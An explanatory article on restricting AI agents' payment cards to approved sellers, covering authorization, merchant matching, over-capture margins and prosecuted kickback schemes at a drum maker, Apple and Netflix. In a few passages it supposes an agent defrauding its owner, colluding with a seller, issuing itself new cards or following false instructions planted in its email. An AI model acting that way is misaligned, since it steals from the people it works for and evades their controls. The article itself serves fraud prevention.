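# Vendor allowlists for AI agents' payment cards, and fraud by approved sellers

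## What a vendor allowlist is and which thefts it stops

A vendor allowlist is a list of the sellers a payment card can pay. The issuer, the company that provides the card, declines payments to anyone else. Businesses used these lists on employees' cards before using them on the cards of AI agents, which are software programs that carry out tasks like booking a flight or reordering stock without a person taking each step. An agent can spend money in seconds, and it may do so because of a mistake, a malicious instruction or a stranger's false invoice. The allowlist limits where the money can go, but the issuer does not check whether an approved seller charges a fair price or delivers anything.

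### Why companies give agents their own cards

Companies use agents to buy supplies, book travel and pay vendors. Giving an agent a card means no employee has to type in payment details for each purchase, according to *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card*, an article from the payments news outlet PYMNTS. The quickest way to do this is to give the agent a card number the company already has, but that exposes the card's whole credit line and mixes the agent's purchases with everyone else's. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with credit cards when customers hand over their card details.

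The usual alternative is a separate virtual card, which is a card number without a physical card. A company can cancel one without affecting its other cards. American Express says that, depending on the issuer, the company can also set a maximum amount and an expiry date, and restrict the number to certain merchant names or category codes.

Mercury, a US financial technology company, began selling virtual cards made for agents in August 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) reports its chief executive as saying that customers had already been issuing ordinary virtual cards to agents by hand. According to Mercury's help page, *Agent cards*, an agent can fetch the card number, expiry date and security code and enter them at checkout. It cannot raise its own spending limit, unfreeze a frozen card, create another agent card or read the number of any card it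 hasn't been given. Mercury argues that this caps the customer's exposure at the limits on the agent cards that people created, even if the agent goes badly wrong. The cap matters because Mercury holds the customer responsible for its agent's purchases, as an employer is for an employee's, though the customer keeps its usual right to dispute a charge.

### Who takes part in a card payment

The budget owner is the person or company whose money the agent spends. The agent chooses the purchase and enters the card number, and the issuer approves or declines the charge. The seller's acquirer is the bank or processor that gives the seller an account for card payments and collects the money for it. *Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, lists the cardholder, issuer, acquirer and merchant as the four parties in the Visa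 and Mastercard networks. An AI agent is not a fifth party, because it spends on the cardholder's account.

Many small sellers sign up with a payment facilitator instead of contracting directly with an acquirer. A facilitator is a company, such as Square, that takes card payments on behalf of many smaller businesses. Under the OCC handbook, the acquirer is responsible for the facilitator and for the sellers under it. Companies on the seller's side of the network therefore decide whether a new business can accept cards, and the budget owner has no say.

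A card payment has two stages. Authorization happens at the moment of purchase, when the acquirer sends a request through the network and the issuer answers it. Settlement, the transfer of the final amount, usually follows within one or two days, according to *Issuing for agents*, the documentation for Stripe's service that lets businesses create cards for their agents. The final amount can differ from the authorized amount.

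Stripe's sample authorization request shows the kind of information an issuer receives. It describes a charge of $99 from "Acme Supplies", a San Francisco business with category code 5045, on a card tagged with the name of the supplier it is for. The sample has no field for the goods, their unit price or a delivery date. An issuer with this information can check the seller against a list, but it cannot tell what was bought or whether $99 was a reasonable price.

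### Limits, blocklists, categories and allowlists

Suppose a small company gives an agent a virtual card with a limit of $10,000 a month and five approved sellers: a cloud-hosting provider, an office-supplies dealer, a printing company, a courier and a packaging manufacturer. The agent decides what to order and when. An employee keeps the list, and the agent cannot edit it. The limit covers the card as a whole, so any one of the five sellers could charge the full $10,000.

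A spending limit caps the amount of a payment but doesn't control who receives it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent takes a cheaper quote from a different seller, the charge is within the limit but isn't what the company approved. An agent with only a spending limit could also send $10,000 to a stranger.

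A blocklist names the sellers that a card may not pay and allows all others. It is useful against sellers already known to be a nuisance. In its product announcement *Announcing merchant restrictions*, the US card company Ramp gives the example of a vendor that makes it hard for customers to cancel an account. A blocklist is little use against sellers the cardholder doesn't yet know about, such as a company that a thief registered last week.

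Category restrictions rely on the merchant category code, a four-digit code for the seller's type of business. In Stripe's example, a card for booking travel works at airlines and hotels but not at restaurants or shops. Some products for agents use such restrictions. The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents* lists controls by category, amount, currency, geography and validity period, but does not mention controls by named seller. A fake company passes a category check if its code falls in an allowed category.

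An allowlist is the narrowest of the four. Ramp's version, built for employees' cards, lets a company restrict a card to one or more named sellers. Mercury announced in its August 2026 release that businesses can restrict merchants by name or by category code. *AI Agent Payment Solutions in 2026, Compared*, from the card provider Privacy.com, describes cards that a user can lock to a single merchant. Ramp also lets a company allow whole categories plus some named sellers. This is much looser than a true allowlist, because any business in an allowed category can charge the card.

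The table applies each control on its own to two bad payments in the example.

| Control | $4,000 to a new company that sells nothing | $4,000 to the approved printer for work worth $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit of $10,000 | Goes through | Goes through |
| Blocklist | Goes through, unless someone has already listed the company | Goes through |
| Category restriction | Goes through if the company has an allowed code | Goes through |
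| Allowlist of five sellers | Issuer declines it | Goes through |

### The theft that the list stops

The left-hand payment is a fictitious-vendor scheme, in which the thief sets up a company that sells nothing and uses it to invoice the victim. The thief might be an employee who directs the agent, an outsider who has planted false instructions in its email, or the agent itself, if it were working against its owner and able to open the accounts. The thief registers a consultancy, opens an account with a payment facilitator and sends an invoice for $4,000 of advice that nobody gave. The agent then enters the card number. With only a $10,000 spending limit, the issuer approves the payment, and the thief has the money after settlement. With the allowlist, the issuer declines the payment because the consultancy is not one of the five approved sellers.

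The issuer reaches that result without knowing that the invoice is false or that anyone has corrupted the agent. The control's main advantage is that it does not depend on the agent's judgement, so it works even if the agent is dishonest or gullible.

The scheme is common enough among human employees to appear in fraud statistics. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated. It counts shell companies among "billing schemes", in which someone gets an employer to pay invoices for fictitious goods, inflated amounts or personal purchases. Billing schemes appeared in 21% of the cases, with a median loss of $90,000 and a median duration of 14 months. These figures don't separate fictitious vendors from other kinds of false billing, so their share of the 21% is unknown. The cases also come from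 investigators' files, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary company suffers the fraud.

Employees have also carried out the scheme with payment cards. The Washington Times (2025) reported on an IT worker at the US Geological Survey who made PayPal accounts for three fake IT vendors and used a government charge card to send himself more than $1 million through them, in thefts that spanned 15 years. An allowlist controlled by someone else would have blocked those payments at the first attempt. He also charged more than $120,000 in personal expenses, including $590 of Disney toys. An allowlist that included a general retailer would have stopped fewer of these purchases, because the issuer would have approved the charge and an honest shop would have filled the order.

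A planning manager at HP opened accounts with PayPal, Stripe and Square, passed them off as accounts of legitimate vendors, paid them with credit cards and uploaded falsified invoices to HP's system. She took at least $4.8 million, according to the IRS's *Former HP planning manager sentenced to three years in prison*. She told Square that the money was going to HP's approved vendors, and an issuer that compared only names might have approved the charges. Using another seller's name takes little skill. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, describes a secretary with access to company credit cards who opened her own Square account and embezzled $550,000, and it notes that Square lets users change the account name that a paying customer sees. Whether an allowlist would have stopped either woman depends on whether the issuer identifies approved sellers by name, which anyone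 can type, or by the merchant ID that an acquirer assigns.

The protection also depends on who controls the list. An employee who manages it can add the shell company, and the issuer will then approve every invoice. An agent that can issue itself a new card can bypass the list. Mercury prevents this by letting only people create agent cards. Stripe describes a set-up in which a business with the right access can ask an agent to create cards, so a business that wants to confine an agent has to avoid giving it that access.

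The list also makes stealing the card number much less attractive. Mercury warns that once an agent has fetched the card details, they sit wherever the agent runs, including the AI platform behind it. Someone who copies them can pay only the five sellers on the list. Ramp, advertising its own product, claims that merchant-specific cards reduce the threat from stolen cards to "near zero", but it gives no figures. The reasoning is sound for a thief who wants to pay himself or shop freely, but weaker for one who would accept goods from a listed seller, such as printer ink from the office-supplies dealer.

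### How an approved seller can still drain the budget

None of this stops the right-hand payment in the table. The printer is on the list and the charge is under the limit, so the issuer approves it. An approved seller can drain the budget by colluding with someone on the buyer's side or by overbilling alone, and an outsider can drain it by taking over the seller's account or name.

Collusion needs an accomplice inside the company. For example, the printer might invoice $4,000 for $2,500 of brochures and pay a $500 kickback to the employee who gives the agent its instructions. In return, the employee steers orders to the printer and makes sure that nobody queries the bill. In the extreme version, phantom delivery, the printer bills for brochures it never supplies. An agent could itself be the accomplice if it had some reason to favour the seller. With an allowlist, a thief has to recruit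 one of five real companies instead of inventing one. That is harder, but real suppliers do join in frauds against their customers. In ACFE's chart of who else took part in the frauds it studied, vendors make up 29%, compared with 48% for other employees.

A seller acting alone can overbill a buyer who doesn't check the charges. Some overbilling is fraud and some is carelessness, and the two can be hard to tell apart from a single invoice. Stripe mentions suppliers that ship part of an order and charge for all of it, and gives an example of a charge approved at $75 that settles at $92. Ramp complains of software trials that turn into unwanted paid subscriptions, and recommends a separate card for each seller with a hard limit on it. In the example, five cards with $2,000 limits would keep the printer from taking the courier's share of the budget, but the owner still wouldn't know whether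 the printer's prices were fair. ACFE's figures can't be used to estimate how common this kind of overbilling is, because its survey covers only frauds in which people abuse their own jobs.

The remaining danger is theft by an outsider, which can happen even when the seller and the agent are honest. A thief who breaks into the courier's payment account, for example with a stolen password, can send charges through it and redirect the proceeds, while the issuer sees the usual merchant ID. An impostor who only uses the courier's name may not have to break into anything if the issuer matches merchants loosely or the buyer accepts new payment details without questioning them. The courier will probably notice eventually that money is missing from its account. The budget owner may take longer, since every charge on the statement carries the name of a company it approved.

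## How a card is tied to approved merchants

An issuer applies an allowlist at authorization by comparing the details in the seller's payment request with those on the list. How well this works depends on which details the request contains and which of them the issuer compares. The seller then collects the money in a separate step, and the issuer does not check the list again.

### One charge from checkout to settlement

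Suppose the agent orders $99 of printer ink from Acme Supplies, the seller in Stripe's sample request, and enters its card number at checkout. Acme's acquirer sends an authorization request through the card network. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes what happens next on a card issued through Stripe:

1. Stripe checks that the account holds enough money, that the card is active and that the charge fits the card's spending controls. These are fixed rules that the business set in advance, such as a monthly limit. If a check fails, Stripe declines the charge immediately.
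2. Stripe sends the details to the business's own server, if the business has set one up to receive them.
3. The server has two seconds to approve or decline the charge.
4. Stripe records the decision. If the answer is yes, it sets aside $99 of the business's balance.

To collect the money, Acme must then send a capture, a message that claims the approved amount and begins settlement. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, a capture normally follows within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days.

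Stripe states that spending controls, the business's own rules and the card's status don't apply to captures, and that captures of approved charges always succeed. If an employee takes Acme off the list or freezes the card an hour after the order, Acme still gets its money. A hotel could collect on an approved booking weeks after the company stopped using that hotel.

Some captures arrive without any earlier approval. Stripe's *The Transaction object* says that acquirers can force a capture through "in some cases", so the issuer has no chance to check the seller first. Stripe doesn't say which cases these are or how common they are.

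An expiry date also offers limited protection, because Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards. An approved seller can therefore keep billing for a subscription until someone cancels the card.

### What the issuer receives

Stripe's *The Authorization object* shows a fuller record than the Acme sample, adding the seller's state, postal code and merchant ID. Other fields record whether the address, security code and expiry date entered at checkout match the card. These checks can catch a thief who has only some of the card's details. An agent has all of them, so it passes the checks regardless of what it buys.

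The merchant's name and ID come from two fields of the standard message that card networks use. According to Mastercard's *Glossary*, the merchant ID has 15 characters, and the name field holds the raw text that appears on the cardholder's statement, typically the merchant's name, city and state run together.

| Information | At authorization | After capture |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Expected amount | Final amount |
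| Seller's name, city and country | Yes | Yes |
| Category code | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant ID | Yes | Yes |
| Line items, quantities and unit prices | No | Only if the seller supplies them |
| Proof of delivery | No | No |

For goods other than fuel, the issuer has to decide whether to approve a purchase from the total alone. On cards for vehicle fleets, Stripe receives some details of the fuel with the authorization record, although some of these arrive only after the driver has filled the tank.

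### The two-second window

Stripe's ready-made controls are coarser than an allowlist. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* lists restrictions by category and country, and limits on amounts. In May 2026, Stripe also had a control based on merchant IDs, but it was in private preview, so customers had to ask for access.

The control was probably not generally available by August. Stripe's (2026) product changelog for March to June doesn't list it. In August, Stripe's *Class*, a programmers' reference, listed seven spending controls for a new card, none of which accepted a merchant ID.

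A business without access to the preview can still build an allowlist on its own server. In Stripe's sample, the business has tagged the card "supplier_acme", and the merchant's name in the request is "Acme Supplies". The tag has no effect by itself, so the business has to write a program that recognizes the two as the same company and declines the charge if the request has any other name.

Besides checking the seller, the program could use the order number on the sample card to look up the order and decline a charge above the expected price. Stripe suggests this check and another for an unusual number of purchase attempts in a short time. Two seconds should be enough for these checks but not for asking an employee, so the program has to decline any charge that needs a person's judgement and let the agent try again later.

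The weak point is when the server fails to answer, because Stripe then approves or declines the charge according to a default the business has chosen. If the default is to approve, the allowlist stops working whenever the server is down, which an attacker could try to cause by overloading it. Declining by default also blocks genuine purchases during an outage, but it is the better choice for a card meant to restrict an agent.

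If a business never sets up a server, Stripe approves every charge that passes the fixed rules. If Stripe is too slow to answer the card network, in some set-ups the network decides from instructions that the business left in advance.

### Ways of matching a merchant

Category codes need the least upkeep. The business picks from a standard set of codes, and the card's settings usually don't have to change when a seller opens another shop. But a thief's company with an allowed code also passes this check.

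Merchant IDs are much more exact. Visa Commercial Pay, Visa's service for paying suppliers with virtual cards, lets a business limit charges to a single merchant ID. Visa must first switch the feature on for the card's issuer. The payments company Checkout.com accepts a list of IDs to allow or block, according to its *Card controls* documentation.

The list of approved merchants is hard to compile. Galileo's *Merchant ID Control Design*, a guide from a company that processes card payments for issuers, explains that a merchant ID belongs to one point of sale, such as a shop or a website, not to a whole chain. A courier with a website and two counters could therefore have three IDs, and the customer has to enter each one in full. The IDs often change when a merchant replaces its card readers, and a website that sells for other companies uses a different ID for each of them.

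Stripe warns that different card networks may use different identifiers for the same seller. An allowlist that a business compiled from its Visa payments might therefore fail when the agent pays with a Mastercard.

Galileo has no directory of merchant IDs and tells customers to compile their own. Customers can ask the seller for its ID or copy it from the record of an earlier payment. Copying doesn't work for the first purchase, because Galileo reports the ID only after checking the charge against the allowlist. The customer has to make that purchase under looser rules or trust the ID that the seller provides. An impostor could pose as the seller and send an employee the impostor's own merchant ID.

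Adding a seller's ID to a card's approved list doesn't necessarily block other sellers. At Galileo, it creates an exception to the card's category rules, so the card works at that seller even if the rules would otherwise refuse its category. A business that wants a card to work at only five sellers also needs category rules that block the rest. It can't use Galileo's category blocklist for this, because the blocklist overrides approved IDs.

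The most common failure of a merchant ID list is declining a genuine charge. If the printer moves to another acquirer and gets a new ID, the agent's next order won't go through until an employee updates the list. The company loses time but no money, though repeated failures give employees a reason to loosen the restriction.

Matching by name avoids much of this work, but the same merchant can appear under different names, such as "Amazon.com" or "AMAZON MKTPL" for Amazon purchases. Some companies clean up the names first. Airwallex's *Merchant Brand Controls* describes a setting on the company's business cards that allows a brand such as Uber, whatever raw text comes with the charge. Mastercard sells a look-up service that matches the raw text against its dataset of businesses and returns a standard name.

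Mastercard's service looks for an exact match by default but also offers fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. A business that uses the score for an allowlist has to choose a cut-off. A low cut-off admits more lookalikes, while a high one rejects genuine sellers whose names are truncated. Stripe has been testing fuller merchant data, including location and any third parties to the sale. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* lists real-time spending controls among the uses of this data, but the feature was also in private preview.

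Even an exact name match wouldn't expose a fraud like the HP manager's, but a newly opened account should not have the real vendor's merchant ID. A business can therefore check both, decline any charge with a familiar name but an unfamiliar ID, and then have an employee call the seller on a known number.

Some virtual cards need no list, because each card locks to the first merchant that charges it. Fluz, which issues such cards, says the first successful authorization sets this lock permanently, and later charges from any other merchant fail. The customer can't specify the merchant in advance.

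Locking a card to the first merchant it pays works well against someone who steals the card number after that purchase, but it doesn't protect the first purchase. If a dishonest or misled agent begins by paying a thief's consultancy, the card locks to the consultancy and will work nowhere else. A company with five approved sellers would need five cards, and an employee rather than the agent should make the first purchase on each. Fluz recommends testing the lock by trying a second merchant, since one successful purchase doesn't show that the lock is working.

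The table shows how each method would handle two thefts and one honest change.

| Method | Thief's company with an allowed category code | Thief's account in an approved seller's name | Approved seller with a new merchant ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category code | Issuer approves | Issuer approves if the code is allowed | Issuer approves if the code is unchanged |
| Merchant ID | Issuer declines | Issuer declines | Issuer declines until someone updates the list |
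| Cleaned-up name | Issuer declines | Issuer may approve | Issuer usually approves |
| First-purchase lock | Issuer approves if this is the first charge | Depends on whether the lock compares names or IDs, unless this is the first charge | Depends on whether the lock compares names or IDs |

### How a seller can collect more than the approved amount

After the issuer approves a charge, the seller may be able to collect a larger sum, for instance by requesting an increase. A hotel with approval for $100 can request another $20 for room service, and Stripe puts the increase through the same checks as the original charge. If the business declines the increase, the approval stays at $100.

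The other way is over-capture, in which the seller claims more than the issuer approved. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* explains that card network rules oblige the company to honour these claims within certain margins. Airwallex reproduces the margins from one network's rules without naming the network. The last column below applies these margins to a charge approved at $75.

| Type of purchase | Permitted excess | Highest total on $75 |
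|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, bars, taxis, hairdressers and spas | 20% | $90.00 |
| Hotels and cruise lines | 15% | $86.25 |
| Car rental | 15% or $75, whichever is greater | $150.00 |
| Other purchases that the cardholder makes remotely, such as online | 15% | $86.25 |

These margins vary by network, country and type of business, so Stripe's *Enable overcapture*, a guide for sellers, gives no single percentage. The last row would cover most of an agent's online shopping if the network treats the agent's purchases as the cardholder's own, but it wouldn't cover a subscription renewal that the seller starts.

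In Stripe's example, a $75 approval settles at $92. The $17 difference is about 23% of the approved amount, which is more than any percentage in the table and $5.75 above the maximum for an ordinary online purchase. The extra $17 still leaves the account, because Stripe lets captures of approved charges through, and the business then has to dispute the charge. Stripe's sample dispute is for the full $17, but Stripe doesn't say whether the network would return all of it or only the part above the permitted margin.

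The same percentages come to more money on larger orders. If the printer has approval for $4,000, a 15% margin lets it collect $4,600 without another request. A company that spends its whole $10,000 monthly limit online could pay $11,500. To keep the total under $10,000 even if every seller takes the full 15%, the company would have to set the limit at about $8,695. The lower limit wouldn't protect it against forced captures or claims like the $92 one, which go beyond the margin.

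Stripe acknowledges that tips and fees can also push spending over a limit when sellers add them later. Its running total of spending can also lag by up to 30 seconds, and an agent could easily place several orders within seconds, which a person would rarely do. Suppose the agent has spent $9,000 of its $10,000 monthly limit and places three $900 orders within ten seconds. Each order fits within the remaining $1,000, so if the total hasn't updated, Stripe could approve all three and bring the month's spending to $11,700.

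The balance behind the card separately limits spending, because Stripe checks for sufficient funds and sets aside each amount it approves. A company can limit its exposure by keeping little more than the month's budget in that account. However, Airwallex warns that an over-capture can push a balance below zero.

To notice an over-capture, the business has to compare each final charge with the amount it approved. Stripe suggests having an agent do this, but a company worried about its purchasing agent should use separate software. The comparison also requires a reliable way to match each charge to its authorization. Marqeta's *october 2026 card network articles under development*, a list of rule changes from a card-issuing company, reports that from October 23, 2026 Mastercard will require issuers in the United States and Canada to be able to receive data that links the two. Refunds are harder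 to trace. Stripe calls linking them to the original purchase "an inexact science" and may attach a refund to an unrelated charge.

### When itemized data reaches the issuer

Sellers can send more detailed information with a card payment, called Level 3 data. Stripe has fields for each item's description, quantity, unit cost and total, and for the seller's order number. Some industries have special fields, such as the passenger's name and route for a flight, or the number of nights for a hotel stay.

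These details appear on the transaction record, which Stripe creates only after the seller captures the money, so they arrive too late for the two-second check. Stripe also describes them as optional. In *Connector Improvement*, a request on the support forum of the data company Fivetran, Yan identifies the fields as Level 3 data, and a reply explains that merchants choose whether to fill them in. Neither post gives a figure for how many do.

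When the data does arrive, it can reveal an inflated price. Suppose the printer agreed to supply 5,000 brochures at $0.50 each, a total of $2,500, but charges $4,000. If it reports 5,000 brochures at $0.80 each, a program can compare that with the order and flag the unit price the same day. In a newer approach, the buyer signs a list of items beforehand, which would give the program a trustworthy order to compare against.

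However, the seller writes the itemized data, so a dishonest seller can falsify it to pass the check. The printer could report 8,000 brochures at the agreed $0.50, which also comes to $4,000. The unit price would then be correct, so the program would also have to check the quantity against the order. If an accomplice had changed the order to 8,000, the quantities would match, and the company would discover that 3,000 brochures were missing only by counting the delivery.

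## Kickback schemes run through real suppliers

Kickback schemes get past an allowlist because the company pays only an approved seller. The seller overbills the company and shares the excess with an insider, typically an employee who can place orders or approve bills. US prosecutors have described several of these schemes, including one that cost a manufacturer $29.5 million.

### How the scheme creates money to share

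The printer in the earlier example can turn an honest $2,500 invoice into a $4,000 one through a phantom delivery or an inflated price.

| Invoice | Brochures billed | Brochures delivered | Unit price | Total | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5,000 | 5,000 | $0.50 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Phantom delivery | 8,000 | 5,000 | $0.50 | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| Inflated price | 5,000 | 5,000 | $0.80 | $4,000 | $1,500 |

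Either method gives the printer $1,500 for which it did no work. The printer pays part of this as a kickback to the employee who instructs the agent. If they split the money evenly, the employee would get $750.

A company can discover that it was billed for brochures that never arrived by counting the boxes. Counting is harder for supplies that it uses up quickly, and impossible for advice and other services. If all the brochures arrive but the price is inflated, someone can notice the fraud only by knowing what other printers would charge, which is difficult for goods made to order.

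The printer pays the kickback separately, from its own account, often to a company that the employee owns. The budget owner's issuer sees only the $4,000 charge from the printer.

### The Harford County drum case

The victim, which prosecutors call Company 1, was a family-owned business headquartered in New York that makes oils and extracts for the food industry and stores and ships them in drums. At its two factory sites in Harford County, Maryland, facility managers Eugene DiNoto and Elliott Kleinman bought the drums and could authorize payment of the suppliers' invoices. The IRS's *Longtime employee of a Harford County, Maryland manufacturer pleads guilty* (2022) describes DiNoto's guilty plea, which gives the fullest account of what they did.

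The main supplier was Tunnel, Barrel & Drum, a New Jersey wholesaler. Its owner, Anthony Urcioli, first approached the managers in 2012 to sell them drums, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland (*Owner of Steel Drum Company Admits to Defrauding Over $20 Million*). After the company became a supplier, DiNoto told Urcioli that it could keep the business only if it billed for more drums than it delivered. Urcioli agreed in exchange for half of the extra money.

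The scheme ran until January 31, 2020, and followed a routine:

1. At least once a week, DiNoto told Urcioli how many drums he really wanted. In the same conversation, he told him how many more to bill for without delivering them.
2. Urcioli wrote invoices that covered both the real and the imaginary drums.
3. DiNoto approved the invoices and sent them to headquarters, which paid them.
4. Urcioli worked out the kickbacks on a handwritten ticket and mailed a copy to the managers' homes with their checks.

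Urcioli's side kept half of the money for the undelivered drums, and DiNoto and Kleinman split the other half 75/25. For every $10,000 of undelivered drums, the supplier kept $5,000, DiNoto got $3,750 and Kleinman got $1,250.

When an invoice didn't match DiNoto's instructions, he asked Urcioli to correct it or adjust the kickbacks. Sometimes he fixed an arithmetic mistake on the ticket himself and emailed back a photo. Urcioli made the checks payable to Sandpiper Enterprises and EDK Management, companies linked to DiNoto and Kleinman, and wrote "drums" on them. This made the checks look like payments to other drum wholesalers and let Urcioli deduct them from his companies' taxable income as a cost of goods. The scheme left a lot of evidence in the supplier's files and the managers' bank accounts, where Company 1 had no reason to look.

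In December 2013, Urcioli told DiNoto that he owned a second supplier, Hartford Fibre Drum. DiNoto waited to bring it into the scheme until he had records proving it was a legitimate company, according to *Longtime Employee of Harford County Manufacturer Sentenced to 42 Months* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland). Hartford could have supplied similar records if Company 1 had asked for them before approving it.

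Between 2012 and 2020, the two drum companies falsely billed Company 1 for $20,300,757, or about $48,000 a week. They kept about $10,150,000. DiNoto received about $7,071,000 and Kleinman about $2,307,000, which is close to the agreed 75/25 split. These three amounts total about $772,000 less than the false billing, and prosecutors don't explain the difference in their announcements. DiNoto also ran the scheme with other drum suppliers, whose invoices added $9,197,181, for a total loss to Company 1 of $29,497,938.

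Company 1 relied on DiNoto to check its invoices. The indictment, described in the IRS's *Two Bel Air men facing federal indictment for $13 million scheme* (2021), alleged that company representatives asked him to review the drum invoices for accuracy, and that he certified them even though they included charges for tens of thousands of drums the suppliers had never sent. The accounting department then paid the invoices. Counting the drums on site might not have shown whether the suppliers had delivered them all, because the company shipped products in the drums and a low count could mean that many had left the factory.

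None of the official accounts explains how Company 1 discovered the fraud. According to the indictment, DiNoto held his position until about January 2020, when the false billing ended. The indictment described a $13 million scheme lasting five years. By the time DiNoto entered his plea, eight months after the indictment, prosecutors said the scheme had lasted eight years and involved more than twice that amount.

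In July 2025, a judge sentenced DiNoto to 70 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Longtime employee of Harford County Maryland manufacturer sentenced to federal prison* (2025). Kleinman had already been sentenced to 42 months, and Urcioli, who died that April, to time served. The Daily Record's *Harford County man sentenced in $29M fraud scheme* reports that the court ordered the three men jointly to repay $19,300,757, about $10.2 million less than the total loss.

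### A supplier that filled real orders first

One of the other suppliers belonged to DiNoto's brother Robert, who worked in real estate. Robert asked Eugene how to start a drum company, and Eugene told him that existing suppliers were defrauding Company 1. Robert then began selling drums as American Pride Distributors, using a company he already owned. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland's *Owner of New York Commercial Drum Company Pleads Guilty* describes what he did next.

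American Pride did not make or recondition drums. When Eugene sent the first orders, Robert bought the right number from an actual manufacturer, had them shipped to Maryland and billed Company 1. The brothers did this to create a normal pattern of sales. After that, Robert started mixing invoices for drums he never delivered with genuine ones.

In early 2017, for example, he sent four genuine invoices, numbered 1555 to 1558, for $19,223, $19,419, $18,038 and $20,908. Invoice 1559, which charged $19,448 for 358 new steel drums, was false. The amount was $51 more than the average of the previous four, so a check for unusual amounts would not have flagged it. The invoice number, product and seller were also what Company 1 would have expected.

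From December 2016 to August 2019, American Pride collected $257,181 for drums that didn't exist. Prosecutors probably included this sum in the $9,197,181 from other suppliers, since subtracting it leaves exactly $8,940,000. Robert DiNoto received six months in prison and six months of home detention, according to the IRS's *Owner of New York commercial drum company sentenced to federal prison* (2023).

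Some companies might approve a new seller after a few successful orders, or raise its limit as its record grows. American Pride would have passed such a test because its early deliveries showed that it could supply drums, though they were no evidence that it would continue to. Building that record also cost American Pride little, because Company 1 paid for the real drums. A thief using this method needs enough money to buy the first shipment, and the customer's payment can fund the next one.

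Requiring a long record of good orders still helps against a crude fictitious vendor, which has nothing to ship. It also delays theft, and a thief may give up if the wait is long enough. But if a rule automatically trusts a seller after five good orders, a patient thief knows how many to fill before stealing. The rule is more dangerous if it also raises the seller's spending limit, because the false invoices can then be larger.

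Checking who owned American Pride would have been a better test. The brothers hid their relationship from Company 1's employees, and Robert used an alias with them at least once. When Robert's suppliers mistakenly sent emails or invoices for him to Company 1, Eugene told him to make sure it didn't happen again. But the brothers had the same surname, so someone who looked up American Pride's owner and compared the surname with those of Company 1's staff could have found the connection. This check would not have exposed Urcioli, whom the official accounts don't describe as a relative of either manager.

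### Apple's purchases of its own parts

Dhirendra Prasad worked at Apple from 2008 to 2018, mostly buying parts for warranty repairs on older devices. In the IRS's *Former Apple employee admits defrauding Apple of more than $17 million* (2022), prosecutors say he worked with the owners of two real suppliers, Don Baker of CTrends and Robert Hansen of Quality Electronics Distributors. Prasad admitted that he took kickbacks, inflated invoices, stole parts and made Apple pay for goods and services it never received. The schemes began as early as 2011.

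Some of the delivered goods already belonged to Apple. In 2013, Prasad had motherboards sent from Apple's inventory to CTrends. Baker had their components removed, Prasad arranged orders for those components, and Baker shipped them back with an invoice. Around 2016, Prasad sent components from a Nevada warehouse to Hansen, who repackaged them, returned them to Apple, and then billed for them. In both schemes, Prasad and the supplier split the proceeds.

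A delivery count would not have caught the repackaged parts, because Apple had placed an order, the warehouse had received a shipment, and the invoice was for that shipment. But Hansen hadn't bought the parts he was selling. To discover this, someone at Apple would have had to notice that matching parts had left the company's inventory, or ask the supplier where it got them.

Prasad also had a shell company send false invoices to CTrends, which hid Baker's kickbacks to Prasad and let Baker claim tax deductions. Hansen instead paid some of Prasad's creditors directly, so the money never had to pass through an account in Prasad's name.

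A judge sentenced Prasad to three years in prison in 2023 and ordered him to pay Apple $17,398,104, according to the IRS's *Former Apple employee sentenced to prison for conspiracy to defraud Apple* (2023). Prosecutors said he had used his knowledge of Apple's fraud-detection methods to avoid them. A company that gives an agent a card has the same problem if the employee who instructs the agent knows which charges trigger a review.

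### Netflix's contracts with software suppliers

As Netflix's vice president of IT operations from 2011 to 2014, Michael Kail approved contracts with small technology companies and authorized payments to them. In 2021, a jury found that he had taken bribes and kickbacks from companies he did business with. Nine such companies gave him more than $500,000 and stock options, according to *Former Netflix Executive Convicted Of Receiving Bribes And Kickbacks* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2021).

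Kail took part of the money as a percentage of sales. He signed an agreement with Netenrich, which provided Netflix with staff and IT services, to receive 12% of what Netenrich billed Netflix. He later received 15% of Netflix's payments to VistaraIT, which Netenrich owned. The two companies paid about $448,000 to Unix Mercenary, a firm Kail had created with no employees or business premises. If the percentages applied throughout, Netflix paid the two companies about $3.4 million.

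The other arrangements looked like ordinary consulting. In July 2013, the software company Platfora made Kail an adviser and gave him the right to buy up to 75,000 stock options. He then gave Platfora inside information about a competitor's bid, and in September he signed a contract with Platfora for $250,000 a year. His staff objected because they preferred a competing product that Netflix was already paying for. When Netflix's chief executive asked questions, Kail denied working for Platfora, and he resigned as its adviser the following week.

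Kail also held stock options in Sumo Logic when he approved an $800,000 contract with it. His team had told him that its product was performing badly. He wrote to the company that it was becoming "increasingly difficult for me to champion Sumo internally". Many employees who tested products from these start-ups didn't know that Netflix was paying for them and assumed the software was on a free trial.

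Netflix got software and services under contracts that its own executive had signed, and these accounts describe no phantom deliveries or invoices above an agreed price. Netflix lost money by buying the wrong things. An IRS official quoted in the IRS's *Former Netflix executive sentenced to 30 months for bribes and kickbacks* (2021) said that Netflix had agreed to buy goods and services "beyond what the company needed or would have paid for". It may also have overpaid for useful services, since a supplier that could afford to give Kail 12% might have offered Netflix a discount instead.

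This makes the loss much harder to measure than in the drum case. Netflix would have bought some IT services anyway, so the full value of the contracts overstates the loss. The value of the kickbacks is also a poor estimate, because a small payment to an executive can secure a large and useless contract. Prosecutors charged only Kail and none of the suppliers. *Netflix sues Yahoo executive over alleged kickbacks* (Kell, 2014) reported that he had already moved to Yahoo when Netflix sued him in November 2014.

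### Which payments an allowlist would have declined

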